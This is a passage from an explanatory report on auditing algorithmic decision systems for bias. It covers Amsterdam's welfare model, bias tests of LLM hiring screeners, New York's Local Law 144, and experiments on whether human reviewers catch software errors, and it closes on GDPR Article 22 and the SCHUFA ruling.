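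Chance may explain part of it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of only 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of bias. At 20%, the same relative gap would be about 2.1 standard errors. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, and there is some support for that in these calculations. A pilot of this size would also have been too small for the city to show that the model was fair.

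Correcting one gap widened others, including the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had never tested for bias related to parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that groups such as migrant women could still suffer bias that did not show in the overall figures. None of these problems was visible in the model's 15 inputs, which anyone could read.

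In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Unlike with COMPAS, the council could hold an elected politician accountable for keeping the model, and testing gave it specific results to ask about.

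But the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. If the council demands figures only when software makes the selection, officials can avoid scrutiny by removing the software.

A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates had persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs. It then called for an end to the experiment because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A bias test cannot show whether screening everyone is proportionate. The city also did not keep the public record up to date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than current practice. The entry doesn't give the results of the pilot.

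### Language models that read job applications

Employers now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to assess applicants. Auditors can test these models before anyone is hired by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in signs of race or sex, much as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs for real US job advertisements and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the candidate with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. The difference is 2.1% of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Every later model either showed no significant difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points.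 On sex, the oldest model favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the race pairs. A rejected applicant's name may therefore have made no difference in her own case even though the model disadvantaged people like her overall, so explaining a single rejection would not reveal the pattern.

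The direction of bias can also depend on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries, recommend jobs and write short assessments for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. On a salary of $60,000, this would be about $600 to $1,700 a year. An employer whose model favoured women for interviews could still offer them less money if it relied on the model's salary estimates.

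In their first salary test, Keita and colleagues had described the women with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive", so sex was not the only difference. They repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it said to act as a senior expert. Much of the original gap came from the adjectives, which is still a problem if referees describe men and women differently.

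Studies from 2025 had already produced differing results. Keita and colleagues cite a study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In another study, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic details about the job. Black and female candidates then had interview rates up to 12 percentage points higher.

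Opinion questions are a poor substitute for these tests. In *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), all ten models gave answers that favoured female managers when prompted to agree or disagree with statements about leadership. An employer relying on that result would not expect the salary gap that Keita and colleagues found.

All these studies tested models in a laboratory, not an employer's finished system. A recruitment company adds its own instructions and scoring rules, and most of the models tested are older or smaller than the best now available. Still, the results show that an employer cannot assume which group its system favours, or rely on an old audit after the supplier has changed the model. Matched applications also miss the bias that arises when a model marks down career breaks, because the model will treat two identical CVs alike but still reject more mothers.

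### Compulsory audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, summarises these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

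The auditor must be independent and calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. Unlike the four-fifths rule, the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might, however, cite that figure in a discrimination claim.

When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The two shares are equal, so their ratio is 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview.

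The rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Some auditors do more than the law requires. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cover the employer's governance and risk assessment as well as its impact ratios, but an employer looking for the cheapest audit has no reason to pay for the extra work.

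The biggest weakness of New York City's AI hiring law is how it defines the tools it covers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer who says that recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight is exempt. Employers make this judgement themselves, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes their discretion as "unfettered". The paper cites research by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits from the law's first six months.

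That number is hard to interpret because neither applicants nor researchers can tell why an employer has no audit on its website. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law.

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 ineffective. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

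Better call handling would only partly help. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool the employer never told them about, and employers who ignore the audit requirement probably ignore the notice requirement too.

The agency had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies published the results. All 32 had published something, so the comparison does not cover companies that published no audit.

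DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and more technical help. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers who expect never to be investigated.

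Legislators have since moved cautiously. The city's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out the compulsory audit, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). From October 2027, employers there will have to disclose their tools, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Employers therefore have a reason to test, though they may not want to disclose bad results.

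New York's experience shows that employers shouldn't be able to avoid a compulsory audit by arguing that the rule doesn't cover them. Because the city has hardly enforced the requirement, its experience isn't evidence that such audits are useless. The city could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to register that software, whatever weight recruiters say they give the result. Inspectors could then compare the register with the published audits instead of relying on candidates to report tools they may not know about.

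### Insiders, paid outsiders and adversaries

Who conducts an audit affects what it can find and what happens afterwards.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, such as Amsterdam's analysts | Full records and the model itself | Low, since they work for the organisation | Considerable if managers listen, otherwise little |
| Paid outsiders, such as auditors under Local Law 144 | Whatever the client or its supplier provides | Limited, because the client pays | They can refuse to approve a system, but the client can look elsewhere |
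| Adversarial outsiders, such as ProPublica | Public records, or whatever they can obtain | High | Publicity, lawsuits and complaints to regulators |

Insiders in Amsterdam were able to test the caseworkers by the same standard as the model, which no outsider could easily have done. But insiders can also decide not to test for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

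Hiring an outsider does not reliably solve the problem. Deloitte was among the bodies that approved Smart Check before the pilot went wrong. Auditors of hiring systems can also share business interests with employers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, criticise the data and measures that Local Law 144 relies on, while their firm, Eticas, has developed software to help employers comply with it. Their experience informs their criticism, but an auditor who depends on employers for income has reason to avoid losing them as clients. A regulator could reduce this dependence by assigning auditors to employers and collecting the fees itself.

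Adversarial auditors are independent but can struggle to get data. ProPublica relied on Florida's open-records laws, and private employers have no equivalent duty to hand over their applicants' files. Obermeyer and colleagues had both detailed health records and independence from any client, a valuable and uncommon combination, but they still needed the manufacturer to change its product.

An audit in Amsterdam shows one way to give adversarial auditors more access. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city released its model and documentation, but the GDPR prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals by group. This is how Lighthouse Reports found the bias against parents that the city had missed.

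The journalists had to trust the city's totals, and officials could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. A law could require public bodies to run outsiders' tests in this way and let an inspector check the results against the underlying records. Outsiders could then choose the tests without seeing anyone's file, and an office that falsified its results would risk being caught.

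## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

An audit tests the software, but in the benefits office a caseworker reviews each flag before it can affect the claimant's payments. If he could spot every mistaken flag, even a biased model would do little harm to people with correct claims.

Reviewers can fail in opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence against it. A caseworker shows it by confirming a flag for a missing payslip when the payslip is in the file. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. After one obviously wrong flag, a caseworker might stop trusting the model and approve any claim that looks tidy. Telling staff to be more sceptical would reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion, so an office needs to know which problem it has.

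De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that earlier researchers mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. They mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting sales or students' results. Checking a benefits claim resembles diagnosis, because any error is already there when the caseworker opens the claim, whereas a lender who estimates whether someone will default is forecasting.

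The same reviewer can also trust the software about some people and distrust it about others. Selective adherence means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with the reviewer's existing beliefs or stereotypes. A caseworker who confirmed most flags on group B and questioned those on group A could look careful in the office's overall figures.

### A hiring and lending experiment with professionals

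In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany act as reviewers. The team works mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software on the results to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used sex and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

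Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, and earned more for picking someone who had done well. About a third worked without AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the discriminatory AI's. The researchers told participants that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate, and used LIME to show on screen how much an applicant gained or lost for being a man or a woman.

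Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The discriminatory AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but continued to favour Germans. With the discriminatory AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians.

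A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose reviewers would choose the woman in 52 of 100 evenly matched pairs. If the AI changes only five of those decisions, each time from the woman to the man, reviewers will choose the woman in 47. Anyone who watched a single reviewer would see someone who mostly ignored the software.

Participants' own preferences for certain kinds of applicants also affected their choices, but the paper's data show that they did so about as much without AI as with it. The paper concludes that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicants they liked, which sounds like selective adherence. However, the professionals seem to have had these biases already, and the software seems to have neither strengthened nor removed them.

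Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and participants had a financial reason to accept the discrimination. The discriminatory models appeared more accurate than the fair ones, at about 92% against 85% for lending, although the researchers had no separate data to test them on. Real reviewers face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

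### Advice that fits a stereotype

Researchers need cases where other evidence contradicts the advice to test directly for automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) created such cases in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation.

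Some participants believed an algorithm had produced the score, and others believed consultants had. In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typically Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| | Citizens, first experiment | Citizens, second experiment | Civil servants |
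|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Dutch surname | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Moroccan surname | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Participants in all three experiments usually dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, and they never trusted an algorithm significantly more than they trusted consultants. People seem willing to ignore a number when a written judgement clearly contradicts it. Caseworkers may find it harder to disagree with a system, because a benefits file seldom contains a colleague's opinion that the claim is fine.

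The paper's evidence for selective adherence comes from its second experiment, in which citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. This evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if one assumes its direction in advance. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among them, 12.9% dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% the Dutch one, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among those who thought the score came from an algorithm.

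Civil servants, by contrast, were more lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and its staff had checked the flagged families by hand without stopping the discrimination. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms distrusted the algorithm's score much less. A scandal can evidently make reviewers more careful, but the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

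Risk scores in criminal justice have produced clearer racial differences. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Each person judged 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some participants also saw a score from a model that did not use race or sex.

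People who saw the score had a false positive rate of 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for those who didn't. But the model alone had a rate of 10.1%, so on average people made its predictions worse. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be.

To compare the score's effect across races, Green and Chen calculated its influence as

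I = (t − c)/(r − c)

where r is the score, c is the average estimate from people who did not see it, and t is the average from people who did. If c is 30%, r is 50% and t is 44%, the influence is 0.7. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, the influence was about 0.6 for both. A score could therefore raise suspicion of Black defendants more easily than of white ones, but it reassured people equally about both.

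Double counting explains part of the difference. Participants went above the score for people with long criminal records, although the model had already included those records, and Black defendants in the data had more previous arrests on average. A caseworker would make the same mistake if he saw a score of 74 and judged the claim to be even worse because of the missing payslip, which the model had already counted.

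These participants were not judges, and the evidence on judges is mixed. From 2011, Kentucky required courts to consider risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The tool recommended releasing 90% of defendants without bail, but a study that Green and Chen cite found that the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. It also found no effect on racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite another study, by Albright, which found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants and that the racial gap widened.

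A score may also change what officials care about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if they make people give more weight to risk and less to other aims. For example, a caseworker who sees a fraud score may think less about whether the claimant can pay her rent during the investigation.

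### A biased list of equally good candidates

Participants in an American hiring experiment followed the software far more closely than the JRC's professionals did. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people CVs for 16 occupations. These ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers had matched the competing white and non-white men for quality.

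Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or the AI was neutral. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the AI's preference matched a racial stereotype or contradicted it, so selective adherence does not explain the result. Hiring experience made no measurable difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

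This is not quite automation bias either, because nothing in the CVs contradicted the recommendations. The candidates were equally good, so any single choice was defensible. The bias showed only across many choices, and each participant saw just four sets of candidates. The JRC's applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview scores, which may be why professionals disagreed with the software more often.

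A reviewer who handles one case at a time can check a fact or correct a sum, but cannot see a pattern across cases, just as an applicant cannot see one from a single explanation.

### Reviewers who corrected the software

The best evidence that people can catch errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records, that estimates the risk to the children. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the software marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

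The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the model, often zeros in place of real figures, which made some displayed scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, as social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

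False alarms were harder to spot. Call workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. This matters for the benefits office, where a flag on a correct claim is a false alarm. The county's results on race were more reassuring. After the county began using the tool, the share of reports that led to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

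Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also did better than their software. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. For each vacancy, a recruiter could look through a list of recommended candidates before searching the database, or ignore the list. The site hid candidates' names, photos and sex. The table shows women's chance of selection divided by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

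| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiter's choice from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter's own search, ignoring the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter's own search after checking the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the AI's list contacted women at 0.85 times the rate for men overall, closer to parity than either the AI or recruiters who ignored the list. But reviewing the recommendations was not enough by itself. The candidates they picked from the list were slightly less balanced by gender than those other recruiters found without it, and the most balanced results came from searching beyond the list.

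Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of the improvement. The ratios also count everyone in the database as a possible candidate for every job, so a low ratio for electricians could reflect who is qualified as well as who gets overlooked. Kaya works for Jobindex, though the paper reports that the company's AI favoured men.

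Medicine has the strongest test of people and AI working together. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening. Pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the combination works, but it had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how often the radiologists corrected the software.

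### What the successful reviewers had

Reviewers did best when they had information the software lacked. In some of the experiments, the only such information was the kind most likely to make them discriminate.

| Setting | What reviewers knew that the software did not | Cases they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing with the discriminatory AI; sex and nationality with the fair one | Every pair |
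| Green and Chen | Race and sex | Every defendant in their sample |
| Allegheny County | What the caller had said, and the correct records | Calls with high and low scores |
| Jobindex | What they found in their own searches | Candidates on and off the list |

Workers in Allegheny caught the system's errors largely because they could check information independently of the model. When the model wrongly used a zero, the worker could look up the true figure in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the score existed. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might equally have led workers not to check the original records.

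Generative AI can take away this independence without anyone noticing. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used tools such as ChatGPT. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but the software was writing the job requirements, drawing up interview criteria and summarising what candidates had said. A recruiter who reads only the summary will miss any good answer that the software left out. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters were losing skills, especially junior recruiters, who may never learn to judge an applicant unaided.

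Reviewers need time to catch errors. The model in the benefits office flags 1,440 claims a year. Reviewing them takes four hours at ten seconds each, but 960 hours at forty minutes each, which is more than half of one person's working year. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on software. At Jobindex, the balance between men and women improved as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.73 among the candidates they saw to 0.78 among those they clicked on and 0.85 among those they contacted.

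Better software can make people less attentive. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI. A caseworker who finds that 95 flags in 100 are right has little reason to read the next file carefully, although a mistake in it would harm the claimant as much as it would if the system were less accurate.

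Most reviewers also never learn whether they were right. Participants in the JRC's interviews complained about this, and it could explain why confidence was such a poor guide in Green and Chen's experiment. A radiologist who misses a cancer may hear about it when the patient falls ill, but a caseworker who wrongly confirms a flag finds out only if the claimant appeals, and one who wrongly approves a claim will probably never find out. Telling reviewers only how accurate the software is may not help much. In an experiment cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people hardly changed their predictions in response to a score, even after learning that it was very accurate.

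Giving reviewers real authority is harder than granting it on paper. Allegheny's workers declined about a third of the calls marked as mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle does not stop people who have good grounds. The JRC's professionals could choose whomever they liked, but saw their role as representing their employer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

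Reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them. Allegheny's workers investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, and so identified some families whose risk the software had underestimated. Caseworkers in the benefits office don't see unflagged claims, so they can't correct the system's errors in those cases.

### What reviewers change in the benefits office

Suppose the caseworkers are moderately good at catching mistaken flags. They reverse half of the flags on correct claims in group A, but only 30% in group B. In both groups, they also mistakenly reverse 10% of the flags on incorrect claims.

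| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims flagged by the model | 480 | 240 |
| Of these, released by caseworkers | 240 | 72 |
| Correct claims still stopped | 240 | 168 |
| False positive rate before review | 6.7% | 15% |
| False positive rate after review | 3.3% | 10.5% |

Review prevents 312 people, 72 of them in group B, from losing payments they were entitled to. Both groups are better off, and the gap between their false positive rates narrows from 8.3 percentage points to 7.2. But after the review, someone in group B with a correct claim is 3.15 times as likely to have it stopped as someone in group A, up from 2.25 times before.

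After review, each group's false positive rate is its original rate multiplied by the share of its mistaken flags that caseworkers leave in place. They leave 50% in place in group A and 70% in group B, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's rises from 2.25 to 3.15 (2.25 × 0.7/0.5). If caseworkers reversed 50% in both groups, the ratio would stay at 2.25. To bring group B's rate down to group A's 3.3% after review, they would have to reverse 78% of group B's mistaken flags.

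The office should publish both the fall in false positives and the ratio between the groups. Reporting only the fall would make the review look successful without showing the difference between the groups, while reporting only the ratio might lead the office to abolish a review that helps both. The number of wrongly stopped payments matters more to claimants, so the review is worth keeping while the office works on the difference.

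Missing documents could explain the difference without any prejudice. If more files from group B lack a payslip, they contain less evidence that could clear the claimant, so an unbiased caseworker would release fewer of them. The caseworker might fix this by phoning the employer. More documents may not help if the cause is selective adherence, where caseworkers follow the system's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

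The office can see a warning sign in the override rates without knowing which claims are correct. Caseworkers override 30% of flags in group A (288 of 960) but only 20% in group B (96 of 480). Half of the flags in each group are mistaken, so the rates should be similar.

Even perfect reviewers could not raise the share of wrong claims the office catches above 60%, because review does nothing about the 480 wrong claims that the model never flagged. The caseworkers also release 72 wrong claims by mistake, which lowers the share from 60% to 54% in both groups.

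### Making review work better

One popular remedy is to have reviewers form their own opinion before they see the score. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested this with predictions about defendants. In an earlier experiment, judging first had produced the smallest racial disparity of the methods compared, but had not removed it. In the new test, a score higher than people's first estimate still raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen had let some participants choose their own method, and those who judged first were no more accurate than those who started from the score.

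Asking the caseworker to judge each claim before seeing its score has a further difficulty in the benefits office. His queue contains only claims the model flagged, so he knows each one was flagged before he opens the file. To prevent this, the office would have to mix in some unflagged claims and hide which were which. This would take more staff time, but it would also uncover some of the 480 wrong claims that nobody looks at, so it seems better than simply hiding the score.

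Another approach is to tell the reviewer when the model is unsure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty with the formula

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's estimate of the probability that, for example, a claim is wrong. H is 1 if p is 50%, 0.88 if p is 70% and 0.47 if p is 90%. With a cut-off of 0.9, the system would treat every estimate between about 32% and 68% as uncertain. It could then either withhold the estimate from the caseworker or show it with a yellow warning.

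Models' estimates are often less certain for groups with little training data. If the office withheld uncertain estimates, people in those groups would more often get a slower decision from an unaided caseworker, with whatever biases he has. Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings on legal grounds, but leave open whether warnings lead to better decisions. Warnings about uncertainty also don't flag mistakes a model makes with high confidence. For example, a model trained on prejudiced caseworkers' notes may assign a high probability that a correct claim from group B is wrong.

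There is modest evidence that training helps. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people connect race with status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Nobody knows whether this effect would last through a month of ordinary work. The JRC's warning about discrimination did not make professionals less likely to follow the discriminatory AI. Practice may work better than warnings. New caseworkers could learn on files without scores, as Allegheny's caseworkers had done, and return to such files regularly to keep the skill.

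The most useful remedy is to test the reviewers. A fault in Allegheny's system did this by accident, and the benefits office could do it deliberately with copies of old claims that a separate team had already checked. It would attach high scores to some correct claims, put them in the queue and count how many the caseworkers released. Because the claims would be copies, no claimant would have to wait for a payment. The test must also include claims that really are wrong, because otherwise a caseworker who released everything would appear to make no mistakes.

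To test caseworkers for prejudice, the office could make two versions of each file that differed only in details such as the claimant's name, and give them to different caseworkers. If caseworkers released the version from group A more often, differences in the paperwork could not explain it. The test needs a fair number of files. With 100 mistaken flags in each group, release rates of 50% and 30% would differ by about three standard errors, which is strong evidence. With 25 in each group, the same rates would differ by only 1.5.

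Such tests would also give reviewers the feedback they lack. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the results to punish them, and people who expect a test may read more carefully. The office could reduce both problems by planting a few test files every week and giving each caseworker their results privately.

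If caseworkers still release only 30% of the mistaken flags in group B after better training and more time, the office should stop relying on them to correct the model. It can raise the threshold, have the supplier remove address changes from the inputs, or keep paying claimants until someone has verified the flag.

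## When the law counts a human decision as real

To decide whether the benefits office's decisions are human or automated, courts and regulators look at whether its caseworkers had the knowledge, the authority and a real opportunity to change the result. The number of mistaken flags the caseworkers release, 312 of the 720 they review, has almost no bearing on this. The distinction matters to claimants because the special rules for automated decisions usually don't apply to decisions that count as human.

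### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

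*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made it harder for organisations to get round the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces, which the word "solely" seems to allow. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the inputs and their weights secret, and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

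The Court held that the score could itself be the decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA did automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. An agency therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". On a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic to the woman because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't have the information.

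The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Many people would never invoke it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in.

The judgment sets no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court started from the German court's description of what lenders did. Caseworkers in the benefits office confirm 1,056 of 1,440 flags, or 73%, well short of "almost all". On that figure, the model's score is probably not the decision.

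The share of flags that caseworkers confirm is a poor guide to how carefully they work. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 flags are right. A careful caseworker who releases all 50 wrongly flagged files confirms 95% of the flags. A careless one who releases 50 files at random confirms the same share, but only two or three of those files will have been wrongly flagged. To tell the two apart, a court would have to look at what each caseworker did with the files.

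In *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a letter to parliament, the Dutch state secretary for justice (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid) concludes from the SCHUFA judgment that human involvement is not enough by itself. The person involved must be able to judge whether the software was right to select the particular case.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In 2020, a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. There were 171 drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

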